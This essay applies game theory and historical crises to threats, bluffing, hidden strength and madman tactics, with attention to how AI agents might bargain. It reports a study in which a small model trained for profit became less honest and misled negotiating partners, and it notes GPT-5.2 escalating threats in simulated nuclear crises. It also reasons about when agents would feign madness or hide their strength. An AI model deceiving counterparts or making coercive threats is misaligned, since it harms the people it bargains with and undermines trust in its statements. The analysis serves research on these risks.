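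So even a true warning may achieve nothing. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. This had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". When reports came that Britain might fight too, the German chancellor worried that Britain and France might take German mobilisation for a bluff and answer it with a bluff of their own. He was also hiding Germany's endorsement of Austria's plans. He didn't want to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do and pretended to support its proposal for a conference. Fearon thinks this concealment may be why the British foreign secretary didn't see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was much harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

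To be believed, B has to do something that a less resolute B would not do. States build weapons, mobilise troops, sign alliances, or make public promises that their leaders would be punished for breaking. But resolute states differ from irresolute ones in their willingness to risk war, so the most convincing signals tend to make war more likely.

Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, modelled states that dispute two issues at once and found that talk alone can then change what the other side believes and does. A state can sometimes convey with certainty that it will fight unless it gets its way on both issues. Capable agents will usually have more than one thing to bargain over, so Fearon's result probably understates how much they could tell each other.

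### Could a better procedure keep the peace?

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale every time a buyer values an object more than its seller does, even if a good mediator or several rounds of offers replace a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The result applies when each side knows only what the object is worth to them, the two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so neither can be sure that a sale makes sense. It also assumes that both are free to walk away and that no outsider puts in money.

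This is because traders will be honest only if they gain at least as much from honesty as from lying. Suppose the seller values the object at $0 or $90 and the buyer at $10 or $100, with even odds. A sale is worthwhile unless a $90 seller meets a $10 buyer. If every worthwhile sale takes place, a $100 buyer who posed as a $10 buyer would still get the object half the time, whenever the seller's value was $0, and would pay an average of at most $10 when she did. She would gain at least $45 by posing, so she must gain at least that much by being honest. The same is true of a $0 seller, who could pose as a $90 seller. Half of all buyers and half of all sellers are in this position, so the two traders together must gain at least $45 per meeting on average. The sales create only $30 on average, so somebody else would have to supply at least $15.

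The theorem applies when each side's value can fall anywhere in a continuous range. If each side has only two possible values, efficient trade can sometimes be guaranteed. The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar matters equally to people however much money they have. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, if their wealth affects their choices enough, or if their private information has little enough effect on what they want.

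Threats differ from sales because two states always have something to gain from not fighting, while a buyer and a seller may have nothing to gain from trading. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, asked whether any procedure that leaves both sides free to fight could keep the peace for certain. Any procedure's outcome can be reproduced by a simpler one in which each side just reports its type and has no reason to lie, so they only had to check whether any of these honest reporting schemes could keep the peace.

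They found that the answer depends on what the two sides are hiding. If they hide only their costs of war, an arbitrator can keep the peace by giving each side a share equal to its chance of winning. In the example, each side gets 0.5, and both prefer that to war, whatever B's cost. The drawback is that resolute states then get no better terms than irresolute ones. If they did, irresolute states would imitate them, so a state can profit from its resolve only under a procedure that sometimes ends in war. A also may not want the arbitrator, and if it can make a final offer instead, it will, because it gets 0.50 from an even split but averages 0.67 from its gamble.

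Hidden strength is a harder problem. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time, and equals each win half the time. A strong side doesn't know its opponent's strength, so it expects to win 65% of the time and won't accept less than 0.65 minus its cost of war. Weak sides can pass for strong ones, so a peaceful procedure must give each side what a strong one would insist on. Two shares of 0.65 add up to 1.30, but there is only 1 to divide, so both sides can be satisfied only if war would cost them at least 0.30 between them. If it would cost them 0.15, as it would A and a low-cost B, no procedure can rule out war unless an outsider contributes another 0.15.

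The theorems assume that a weak side can say anything a strong side can. If strong sides could prove their strength, weak ones couldn't imitate them and the obstacle would disappear. What the theorems imply for AI systems therefore depends on whether those systems could prove facts like their strength, and whether they would want to.

It is also unclear how many real wars private information explains. If states often hid their strength, leaders should sometimes conclude from an opponent's stubbornness that their own side was less likely to win than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any crisis, although leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's resolve. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. By then, the two sides usually know each other well. Powell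 also argues that Britain fought Hitler in 1939 because it had become more certain of what he wanted. He thinks such wars happen because one side can't commit itself to keeping a settlement, which is the second of Fearon's two explanations. This limits how much fighting opacity can explain, but a state may still gain by hiding things.

### Hiding strength

The states discussed so far lied by exaggerating their strength. A state can also gain by hiding its strength, as China's entry into the Korean War suggests. In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces were advancing through North Korea, and China warned them to stop. Washington discounted the warnings because China was making no visible preparations for war. But China secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They hid by day and had to stand still if an aircraft appeared, on pain of being shot by their own officers. In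 late November, the American command estimated that there were no more than about 70,000 of them. It launched an offensive to finish the war, which the Chinese defeated.

Hiding an army that might have deterred the Americans looks self-defeating if China wanted to deter them. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) explains it with a model in which one side makes a demand and its opponent, if she refuses, decides how hard to prepare for the war that follows. Preparing is expensive and worth it only if the side making the demand is strong. As an illustration, a strong side might win 70% of the time against an unprepared opponent and 50% against a prepared one, while a weak side's chances fall only from 30% to 25%. If preparing costs 0.10, the opponent prepares only if she thinks there is at least a one-third chance that the other side is strong.

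A strong side then has conflicting aims. It wants to look strong while a deal is still possible, but weak if there is going to be a war, because being recognised as strong lowers its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Slantchev shows that it will sometimes make the modest demand of a weak side, accepting worse terms if its opponent agrees so that it has the advantage of surprise if its opponent refuses. An opponent therefore can't treat the absence of a show of strength as proof of weakness, and the strong side, which is best able to clear up the doubt, may prefer not to. Slantchev adds that democracies may be at a serious disadvantage because they find it hard to conceal their resolve. The Korean case fits this account only if China wanted to deter the Americans. Some historians think China was eager to fight, which would make its concealment unsurprising, but Slantchev disputes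 their reading.

Some information is valuable only while it stays secret. Suppose a low-cost B has a surprise weapon that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, but A could build a defence if it knew about the weapon. War is now worth 0.65 to B. A doesn't know this and offers 0.45, so B fights. Both would have been better off if B had received 0.70 of the territory without a war. But if B shows A the weapon, A builds the defence, B's chance of winning falls back to 50%, and B will again accept 0.45. Even a perfect way to prove that the weapon exists wouldn't solve this, because A could use what it learned to defend itself. B faces the same problem when evidence of its strength would also show A where it is weak.

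Japan was in roughly this position before it attacked Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were confident of winning and offered no real compromise in the proposals the two sides exchanged in 1903. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan knew much more than Russia did about the reformed Japanese army, and its spies had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have reduced its chances of winning by explaining how it planned to win.

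### Language models haggling over groceries

*Used Car Salesbots* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested whether language models exploit private information when they bargain over goods such as rice, cooking oil and soap. The same model played both buyer and seller. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a message. If the bid was at least as high as the asking price, they traded at the midpoint, and if they never agreed, both got nothing. The buyer always valued the goods more than the seller did, so both could always gain from a trade. The researchers varied who knew the other side's limit, meaning the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would take. GPT-5.2 graded each informed agent's honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for helping the other side even against the agent's own interest.

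Five off-the-shelf models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba reached a deal at least 97% of the time. When only one side knew the other's limit, that side scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Despite this, the uninformed side took between 58% and 70% of the gain from the trade in all five models, whereas game theory predicts that the better-informed side takes most of it. The uninformed agents opened with extreme demands, usually beyond anything the other side could accept, and their ignorance in effect committed them to a tough position. The informed agents knew that a deal was possible and conceded too much to get it.

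This changed when the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, and rewarded it only for its own share of the gain. They used two training methods and tested the trained models against an untrained opponent. A trained buyer that knew the seller's limit moved the price in its own favour by about 45% of the available gain, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35. A trained seller that knew the buyer's limit moved the price by 35% or 47% of the gain, depending on the method, and its honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72. With the second method, the average price was slightly above what the goods were worth to the buyer, so buyers lost money by trading.

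Dishonesty may well have produced the trained buyer's profits, since almost all of its price advantage disappeared when the researchers suppressed the messages. The trained seller kept its advantage without messages, but its share of successful deals fell from 63% to 2.5%. Its better prices seem to have come from aggressive offers rather than from its messages.

These gains also came at the expense of an opponent that hadn't learned to defend itself. When the researchers trained the model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals. In one condition, the two sides' combined share of the possible gain fell from 90% to 83%. This fits Fearon's argument that each side has reason to mislead and both may end up with less. But the experiment used one small model, trained with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the agents could only talk. It supports the claim that agents trained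 for profit will mislead when nobody can check what they say, though it doesn't show what they would do if they could prove their limits.

### Does repeated dealing punish lies?

One objection is that liars get found out. An agent that bargains repeatedly needs others to believe it, so it can't risk bluffing. Fearon accepts that talk can carry information if the parties are likely enough to meet again in similar circumstances. The grocery experiment doesn't test this objection, because its agents had no memory of earlier deals.

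The example of A and B supports the reply less than one might expect. Suppose B's cost is always 0.35. If B admits this, A offers it 0.15 now and in every later dispute. If B bluffs and A finds out, A offers it 0.15 from then on. This leaves B no worse off than if it had been honest, so the risk of exposure doesn't deter it from bluffing. A may also never find out, because when the bluff works, A gives in and nobody learns whether B would have fought.

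Reputation matters more if B's cost varies from one dispute to the next, perhaps because it cares about some issues more than others. B then sometimes has a true claim that it wants A to believe. If the cost is high in 60% of disputes and A can trust what B tells it, they avoid war altogether and save an average of 0.06 per dispute. Even if A gives B the whole saving by raising its two offers from 0.45 and 0.15 to 0.51 and 0.21, B gains 0.30 immediately by lying and loses 0.06 in each later dispute. B will stay honest only if it expects at least five more disputes, or ten if A catches half of its lies. A can partly make up for the lies it misses by counting B's claims. If B claims a low cost in far more than 40% of disputes, some of the claims are probably false, even if A can't tell which.

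But a concern for reputation can also cause threats to be carried out. If A would take a fight as proof that B's cost of war is low, a high-cost B that is offered 0.15 loses nothing by fighting, since war is also worth 0.15 to it, and it gets 0.30 more next time. Scholars have sometimes explained the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way, and Fearon thinks that small nations such as the Finns and the Chechens have fought losing wars to show that they are hard to subdue. *Goliath's Curse* (2010) argues that militarily strong threateners are especially likely to underestimate how much giving in would damage a target's reputation. They then demand too much or offer too little in return, so greater strength can make their threats less effective.

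The reply also assumes that the agent that lies today will be recognisably the same one tomorrow, which Miller and colleagues doubt of AI systems that can rewrite their own goals. It further assumes that the two sides will have future dealings. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of a long peace doesn't restrain them, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate. A threat that would destroy its target, or leave it permanently powerless, puts the two sides in much the same position.

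## The view that unpredictability makes threats work

According to madman theory, a leader who seems irrational or unpredictable can make a threat believable even if carrying it out would be ruinous. Nobody expects a sensible leader to launch a nuclear attack on a country that can strike back. Exaggerating resolve doesn't make such a threat believable, because the state is still claiming to be sensible and only to mind war less than its opponent thinks.

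### From Ellsberg to Nixon

Machiavelli already thought it wise at times to pretend to be mad. Daniel Ellsberg explained why it might work in *The Political Uses of Madness*, another lecture from 1959. *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, by the political scientist Roseanne McManus, explains that Ellsberg had two kinds of madness in mind. An unpredictable blackmailer seems at least 1% likely to take any given action. Even a 1% risk of war can be enough if the target would lose far more by war than by giving in. A 1% risk would let Alice collect up to $100 from Bob. A blackmailer with abnormal goals may be consistent and calculating, but he doesn't mind war or sees no value in anything short of total victory.

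Schelling also thought rationality can be a handicap in a conflict, and gave the example of mental patients who get their way because others believe their threats to kill themselves. Neither man was advising American presidents to act this way. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant to warn of what America's opponents might do.

Richard Nixon gave the madman theory its name. According to his aide H. R. Haldeman, Nixon said in 1968 that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to stop the war. His staff would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Drezner notes in *Does the Madman Theory Actually Work?* that Nixon later denied the conversation.

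### Extreme preferences, lotteries and lost control

"Madness" covers three different ways of making a threat believable: having extreme preferences, deliberately acting at random, and starting something one can't fully control.

An agent with extreme preferences is easy to predict once others know what it wants. Alice became such an agent when she rewrote her goals so that she valued punishing a refusal, and she gained by letting Bob see the change.

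Deliberate randomness makes a threat cheaper. Suppose Alice hands the button to a machine that she can't stop and that has an 11% chance of pressing it if Bob refuses. Refusing now costs Bob $1,100 on average, so he does better to pay the $1,000. If he refuses anyway, the lottery costs Alice $55 on average instead of $500, and her average cost falls towards $50 as she lowers the chance towards 10%. A threat that she is certain to carry out is worth making only if she thinks the chance that Bob will pay is above one third, but with the lottery, about 5% is enough.

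As with the machine that tossed a coin, Alice can tell Bob all of this. She needs to, because a lottery can't frighten him if he doesn't know about it. If she could prove the odds but kept them to herself, he would have reason to suspect that they were too low to justify giving in. An agent can therefore act unpredictably without hiding its policy.

A random threat still requires commitment. If Alice draws the lots herself, an unlucky draw doesn't make her any more willing to press the button. Randomness reduces the risk of making a threat, but the machine is what makes the threat believable.

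Low odds also leave little room for error. If Bob has hidden $1,000 where the button can't reach it, refusing costs him only $990 on average, so he refuses. McManus similarly argues that when a leader acts on impulse, some opponents who would give in if war were certain will take their chances because it is only possible. Alice could allow for this by raising the odds to 30%, but then each refusal would cost her $150 on average.

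Cheaper threats may also do more harm in total. Suppose only one target in ten would pay, and Alice can't tell which. If she were certain to carry out her threat against anyone who refused, she would lose $350 on average, so she wouldn't make it. With an 11% chance of carrying it out, she gains about $50 on average, so she threatens everyone and ruins about one person in ten.

Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" relies on danger that neither side fully controls. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *The Madman Myth*, explain it with Schelling's example of two climbers roped together near a cliff. A climber who wants something from the other can't credibly threaten to jump, but she can edge closer to the drop, where a gust of wind or a loose stone might take them both over. Leaders can create a similar risk by putting nuclear forces on alert, letting officers in the field decide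 when to fire, or moving troops close to the enemy's.

This danger begins before anyone has refused, unlike the danger in Alice's lottery. Suppose her machine has a 2% chance of pressing the button every hour until Bob pays or she switches it off. Bob gains by holding out for another hour only if he thinks there is at least an 18% chance that she will give up within that hour. Alice gains by letting it run if she thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that he will pay. She can tolerate the risk more easily because the button hurts her much less than it hurts him. In a nuclear crisis, both sides could lose nearly everything, so the outcome depends on which side can stand the risk for longer. Here too, the threatener wants the target to see the danger clearly.

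Secrecy becomes essential only when a sane agent pretends to be mad. McManus describes a model by Acharya and Grillo in which one side may be crazy, meaning that it makes unreasonable offers and always picks the most aggressive option. A rational leader can sometimes get better terms by pretending to be crazy in this way. But this works only while the other side believes the madness is real, which is why Drezner thinks that a leader who talks about using madman theory has already undermined the strategy.

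### When giving in brings no safety

A threat also contains a promise that the target will be safe if it complies. A police officer who shouts "Stop or I'll shoot" gives people a reason to stop. In an example from the political scientist Reid Pauly, the officer adds that she may shoot anyway, which gives people much less reason to stop. Scholars call this the assurance problem, and genuine madness makes it worse.

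Suppose Alice is so erratic that she presses the button with a chance of 30% if Bob refuses and 25% if he pays. Paying costs him $1,000 and leaves a one-in-four chance of losing the other $9,000, so it costs $3,250 on average. Refusing costs $3,000. Bob refuses, although he faces three times the risk that would normally make him pay. If *p* is the chance that she presses after a refusal and *a* is the chance that she presses after payment, he should pay only when

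*p* > 0.1 + 0.9*a*.

A machine that draws lots only after a refusal avoids this problem because *a* is zero. An agent whose outbursts depend little on what others do can't avoid it so easily.

Bob also has to consider what Alice will demand next. If he expects paying now to bring four more demands of the same size, giving in will cost him $5,000 altogether. If refusing would settle the matter, he should refuse unless he thinks the chance of ruin is above 50%. McManus and Andrew Kydd found a similar effect in a formal model of states that can attack even after getting what they asked for. When a state would lose less by going to war, its threats are more believable, but the target can also be less willing to comply, for fear that conceding will leave it weaker in the next conflict.

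McManus therefore separates leaders who seem mad only about certain issues, or only when provoked, from leaders who seem mad about everything. She predicts that seeming mad in these limited ways can help a leader, while seeming mad about everything will do harm, and she illustrates each combination with a case.

| How the leader seems mad | Only on some issues, or when provoked | About everything |
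|---|---|---|
| Extreme preferences | Helpful: Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938 | Harmful: Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush |
| Decisions that ignore consequences | Potentially helpful: Khrushchev over Berlin | Harmful: Gaddafi against Reagan |

In early September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on one man who was "half mad". After meeting Hitler, he told his cabinet that he had seen no signs of insanity. McManus concludes that British officials thought Hitler was calculating but had extreme aims. On McManus's account, they gave way over the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, because they believed or hoped that he wanted only to unite Germans. By the time Britain went to war in 1939, according to Powell, it had become more certain of what Hitler wanted.

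The United States bombed Gaddafi's Libya in 1986 and overthrew Saddam in 2003 instead of conceding anything to either leader. But it was far stronger than both countries and could bear the consequences of attacking, so these two cases don't isolate the effect of seeming mad. McManus had few well-documented leaders to choose from and offers the four cases only as a test of whether the theory is plausible.

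### Nixon and Khrushchev try it

In October 1969 Nixon secretly put some American nuclear forces on alert to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing its ally North Vietnam to negotiate. During the alert, Sechser and Fuhrmann report, 18 B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew straight towards the Soviet Union, turned back just before reaching its airspace, and circled near the border for several days. Shortly before the alert began, Nixon told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to shake his head at the Soviet ambassador and say that the president was out of control.

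The ambassador did report to Moscow that Nixon was becoming emotional and unbalanced about Vietnam. But the Soviet leaders either couldn't tell what the alert was for or took it for a bluff, and they didn't change their policy. Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, blame Nixon's secrecy. He knew that the American public and America's allies would object, so he alerted forces whose movements they wouldn't notice, even if those forces had nothing to do with attacking Vietnam. As a result, Soviet officials saw that something was happening but didn't know why. Seitz and Talmadge's *Why Trump’s Madman Act Doesn’t Work* (2025) mentions some evidence that Moscow thought the Americans wanted it to back off in its border conflict with China.

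Nixon's reputation also worked against him. A Soviet official remarked that Nixon regularly used alerts and leaks to exaggerate his intentions.

The alert was still dangerous. The air force had to relax some of its peacetime safety rules to carry it out, and one armed B-52 came close to an accident. Nixon had increased the risk of a nuclear explosion without gaining any leverage, since the Soviets didn't know about the lapses.

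Nikita Khrushchev made his threats much more openly. In 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to negotiate a peace treaty with East Germany, or he would end their access to Berlin. Seitz and Talmadge describe how he cultivated the image of a madman, partly through drunken threats of nuclear war. The British foreign secretary called him a madman capable of anything, and John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, expected him to commit irrational acts. But Nixon, then vice-president, met him in Moscow and decided his table-pounding was for show.

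The West stayed in Berlin, and Khrushchev settled for a summit. He tried again with President Kennedy in 1961 and ordered a test of the largest nuclear bomb ever made, but by the time it exploded he had dropped the demand and walled off West Berlin instead. Seitz and Talmadge think his threats failed because nobody could believe he would deliberately start a war that would devastate his own country. Madman theory is supposed to make such threats believable, so this case is stronger evidence against it than Nixon's muddled signal.

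They conclude that madman tactics rarely if ever work, based partly on the failures of Nixon, Khrushchev, Saddam and Gaddafi. They don't include Hitler in 1938, the clearest success among McManus's cases.

Schelling's argument depends on leaders fearing that they will lose control of a crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for this fear in 19 crises in which one side used nuclear threats to demand concessions, and found almost none in which leaders worried about an unintended war. Khrushchev did worry about one during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, with good reason. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, American radar gave false warnings of missile launches, and Soviet crews in Cuba shot down another spy plane against Moscow's instructions. But Sechser and Fuhrmann consider his concern a rare exception, and attribute its rarity to the "illusion of control", people's tendency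 to think they control events that they don't.

They also compared more than 200 attempts at military coercion between 1918 and 2001. States with nuclear weapons succeeded slightly less often than states without them, even though a crisis with a nuclear state is more dangerous if it gets out of control. This evidence is indirect, because nuclear states may make larger demands or choose more stubborn opponents.

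### Do leaders who seem mad do worse?

McManus, Gerard and colleagues (2017), in *Trump’s foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a “Madman” advantage*, tested madman theory on a much larger set of leaders. They searched news reports from 1986 to 2005 for leaders described as crazy, insane, irrational, unpredictable or erratic, and compared these reputations with records of military disputes, which include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. They labelled the 20% of leaders with the strongest reputations "really mad".

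These leaders started more disputes than others and were more often the target of disputes that others started. When a leader without such a reputation began a dispute, the other side answered with a threat or force of its own 57% of the time, compared with 43% when a "really mad" leader began one. But the "really mad" leaders were about two-thirds less likely to win, meaning that the other side yielded or the situation changed in their favour. Their targets were less inclined both to hit back and to give in, which is roughly what one would expect if they took the threats seriously but didn't believe that complying would bring peace.

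*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2021), the published version of the test, reaches a more mixed conclusion. A reputation for madness makes it harder to deter challenges. Once a crisis has begun, such a reputation sometimes hurts and may sometimes help. Drezner reports that it may help when it is slight.

Under Bob's rule, how erratic Alice is could matter. If she is slightly erratic, she might press the button with a chance of 15% after a refusal and 2% after payment. Bob then pays, because any chance above about 12% after a refusal justifies paying. If she is wildly erratic, the chances might be 60% and 58%. Bob then refuses, because the chance after a refusal would have to be above 62% to justify paying, even though she is four times as likely as before to press the button if he refuses.

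These statistics can't show that the reputation itself caused the defeats. Leaders who really are irrational make more mistakes, as McManus and colleagues point out, and would lose more often even if nobody noticed their irrationality. A calculating leader who only seemed mad might do better than the figures suggest. The researchers controlled for each leader's history of conflict and reputation for toughness, but they couldn't observe who was pretending.

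Survey experiments avoid this difficulty because the researcher decides what each participant reads about the leader. In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) ran five of them and found that seeming mad gives a leader limited advantages over foreign adversaries but also significantly harms the leader at home, which may cancel the gains. The advantages, though limited, support the theory more clearly than most earlier research had. McManus has since run a survey and experiments. According to *Crazy Like a Fox?*, the abstract of a talk at the business school CEIBS, a reputation for madness makes threats more credible and promises of peace less credible, especially when the reputation is very strong. People answering a survey risk nothing by defying an imaginary leader, so the size of such effects in a real crisis is uncertain.

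### Trump, tariffs and Iran

President Donald Trump has embraced unpredictability more openly than Nixon did. Drezner recounts that during his first term, Trump ordered his trade negotiator to tell South Korea that "this guy's so crazy" he might abandon the two countries' trade agreement at any minute. South Korea renegotiated, though the changes were minor. Trump also threatened to totally destroy North Korea, then met its leader three times. North Korea paused its long-range missile tests but kept its nuclear weapons.

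When Trump raised tariffs in April 2025, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the approach "strategic uncertainty". That November, Seitz and Talmadge argued that it was failing for familiar reasons. Trump had retreated from his most extreme tariffs when markets fell, so others could see that he did mind the costs. He had given Canada several different reasons for its tariffs, which left it unsure what to concede. Canada had also already renegotiated one trade agreement at his request, and he had then reopened the new one. Seitz and Talmadge accepted that he had won concessions, for instance from Britain, but attributed them to American economic strength.

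James Boys of University College London gives a more favourable account in *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026), a Washington Examiner article. He credits the approach with new trade deals and with higher military spending by America's NATO allies. Others repeatedly assumed that Trump was bluffing, about tariffs or about bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and found out too late that he meant it. But Boys also says that Trump was acting on views he had held for decades. If so, extreme preferences made those threats credible, and taking him at his word would have been a sensible response for other governments. There is also no way to test how much American power alone would have achieved under a calmer president.

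The war with Iran is the most serious test so far. By early 2026 some commentators already doubted that the approach could work. Fortune (2026) argued that acting like a madman works only as an exception to normally controlled behaviour, and that people stop paying attention to constant public threats. Al Jazeera's *Can Trump’s ‘madman theory’ reshape Iran and the Middle East?* warned that the approach can backfire against opponents who feel they have nothing to lose.

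The United States and Israel then attacked Iran, and the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route, closed to normal shipping. On 7 April Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again". His deadline for a deal was 12 hours away (Sherman 2026, for PolitiFact), and he was threatening to attack Iran's civilian infrastructure on a huge scale if it passed without one. The Arms Control Association's *A Madman Without a Strategy* (2026) called the threat unacceptable and noted that it could mean either conventional bombing or nuclear weapons.

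A two-week ceasefire followed within hours, and Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site, asked whether the threat had caused it. The timing fits but doesn't prove it. The United States was already bombing Iran, so a threat to bomb it harder was believable even from a sane president. Trump may also have wanted a way out of a deadline he had set himself. If the ceasefire was a concession, it wasn't the main one he had asked for. In *Trump’s Madman Diplomacy Isn’t Working on Iran*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that his threats had not reopened the strait, which had been open before the war.

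It was still the first item on the agenda in August, when Trump announced a "last chance" for Iran. He said he had called off the biggest attack since the Second World War at the request of Gulf leaders and unnamed Iranian officials. According to AP's *President Trump warns Iran of ‘last chance’ to sign a deal* (2026), Iran was betting that it could outlast him, because American munitions were running low and the war was unpopular before November's elections. In late November he was threatening Iran again, and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump threatens new Iran strikes in 2027 if nuclear talks fail* reported that he was considering new attacks by the New Year.

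Repeated ultimatums can reduce a threatener's credibility even if the target never learns what it intends. Suppose Bob thinks Alice presses the button after either 80% or 5% of refusals, and considers the two equally likely. He puts the chance that she would press it if he refused at about 43%, and would pay. Then he sees another person refuse without being ruined, and his estimate falls to 18%. After a second, it falls to 8%, and he refuses. An announced lottery doesn't lose credibility this way. If Alice has proved that her machine presses the button after 11% of refusals, Bob should still expect 11% even after seeing several people in a row refuse without being ruined.

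This calculation applies to Iran only if cancelling the attacks meant backing down. A threatener that stops because the target made a concession keeps its credibility, and outsiders don't know what Iranian officials offered in private. Trump has also carried out some of his threats against Iran, so its leaders can't dismiss the next one.

### Human audiences and other bargainers

Some of this evidence is as much about human politics as about threats. It involves problems that an agent wouldn't have if it acted alone and answered to nobody. The political damage at home that Schwartz found arises because leaders answer to a public that dislikes a leader who seems mad. Nixon could have sent the Soviets a plainer signal if he hadn't needed to hide his alert from voters and allies. Allies and advisers also weaken threats by contradicting them. When President Truman said in 1950 that he hadn't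 ruled out nuclear weapons in Korea, the British prime minister flew to Washington and got him to promise to consult Britain first. In 2017 Trump's defence secretary said publicly that the American goal in Korea was "not war".

Other findings depend on human psychology. McManus cites experiments in which negotiators won concessions by showing anger or emotional volatility, but the results may not carry over to targets that don't respond to emotion. The illusion of control that Sechser and Fuhrmann describe is also a human failing. A bargainer that judged the risk of an accident correctly might back down where a president would feel safe. The poor record of Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" is therefore weak evidence about how it would work between agents that judge risk more accurately.

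The assurance problem applies to any target, human or not, that compares the results of complying and refusing, because it has less reason to comply if it may suffer either way. Any target also needs to know what the threatener wants, and can learn from the threats it has seen abandoned. Sandeep Baliga, a game theorist at Northwestern University, told Kellogg Insight that consistent behaviour deters opponents better than a reputation for unpredictability. A threatener who uses a lottery with fixed, published odds is still behaving consistently, even though nobody can predict the draw.

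Very capable agents could still find it useful to feign madness if others couldn't inspect them. Language models can change their behaviour abruptly. In the nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2 rarely backed up its threats until it faced a deadline, when it escalated and beat Claude in all three games. But an agent that can prove how its machine will behave can make a random threat, with its smaller expected loss, without pretending to be mad. It can also show that the target will be safe if it complies. Agents that can't commit themselves, or can't prove that they have, therefore have the most reason to feign madness.

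## The view that some bluffing always remains

Feigned madness is a bluff, and when it works, other agents imitate it. Once too many agents bluff, targets stop believing the threats and bluffing stops working. Game theorists and some biologists conclude that bluffing should neither take over nor die out. As long as targets can't tell which type of agent they face, the share of bluffs settles at a level that depends on what the two sides stand to gain and lose, and more intelligent agents would arrive at the same level.

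### How many bluffers there is room for

In the original button example, Alice lost nothing by backing down. Suppose instead that it costs her $1,000 in lost reputation.

Suppose also that 1,000 people own such a button, each facing someone in Bob's position. For 20 of them, pressing costs $500, as before. If Bob refuses, these 20 would rather press than lose $1,000, so their reputation commits them just as the $600 deposit would have. For the other 980, pressing would cost far more, perhaps because the police would come after them, so they would back down. Bob can't tell which kind of person he faces. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener with much the same secret, which is how much it would suffer, in reputation or from the reactions of third parties, by carrying out its threat.

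If all 1,000 made threats, only 2% would be real. Bob pays only if the chance of ruin is at least 10%, so he would refuse everyone, and the 980 bluffers would lose $1,000 each. If none of the 980 bluffed, every threat would be real, Bob would always pay, and any of the 980 could make $1,000 by bluffing. The stable number of bluffers is therefore somewhere between 0 and 980.

It has to leave Bob with nothing to choose between paying and refusing. Otherwise he would always do one or the other, and the number of bluffers would change. He is indifferent when exactly 10% of threats are real. With *b* bluffers,

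20 / (20 + *b*) = 0.1, so *b* = 180.

Bluffers must break even too, because otherwise either all of them would bluff or none would. A bluff gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses $1,000 if he refuses, so he must pay half the time. Bob doesn't have to choose at random, as long as half the people in his position have a policy of refusing and the threateners don't know which half.

So 200 people make threats. Their targets pay 100 of them and refuse the other 100, of whom 90 back down and 10 press the button. The committed threateners gain $250 each on average. The bluffers average nothing, the same as the 800 people who make no threats.

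In general, there are (damage ÷ demand) − 1 bluffs for every real threat, which is nine in this case. The chance that the target pays is what the bluffer loses by backing down, divided by the sum of that loss and the demand. Neither formula depends on intelligence. Even if both were cleverer, Bob would still compare the chance of ruin with 10%, and the bluffer would still know that he does. Cleverness might help Bob build a lie detector, but then the types would no longer be fully hidden.

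Under these formulas, a heavier penalty for backing down doesn't reduce bluffing. If backing down cost $3,000, there would still be 180 bluffers, because their number depends only on what Bob stands to lose by paying or by refusing. But Bob would pay three-quarters of the time, so 5 people would press the button instead of 10. A larger demand does reduce bluffing, but it can also increase harm. If the threateners asked for $5,000, Bob would pay only if he thought the chance of ruin was at least even, which leaves room for just 20 bluffers. He would then pay only one time in six, and 16 or 17 of the 20 committed threateners would press the button.

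### Who gains from staying hidden

If everyone's type is visible, the 20 committed people make threats, their targets pay, and nobody presses a button. Each committed threatener gets $1,000, four times as much as before. The others lose nothing, because bluffing earned them nothing on average.

This changes if at least 100 of the 1,000 people are committed. Even if everyone makes a threat, at least 10% of the threats are real, so Bob does at least as well by paying as by refusing, and all 1,000 can threaten him and collect. The table compares the cases with 20 and 150 committed people.

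| | 20 committed, types hidden | 20 committed, types visible | 150 committed, types hidden | 150 committed, types visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 200 | 20 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Payments | 100 | 20 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Buttons pressed | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
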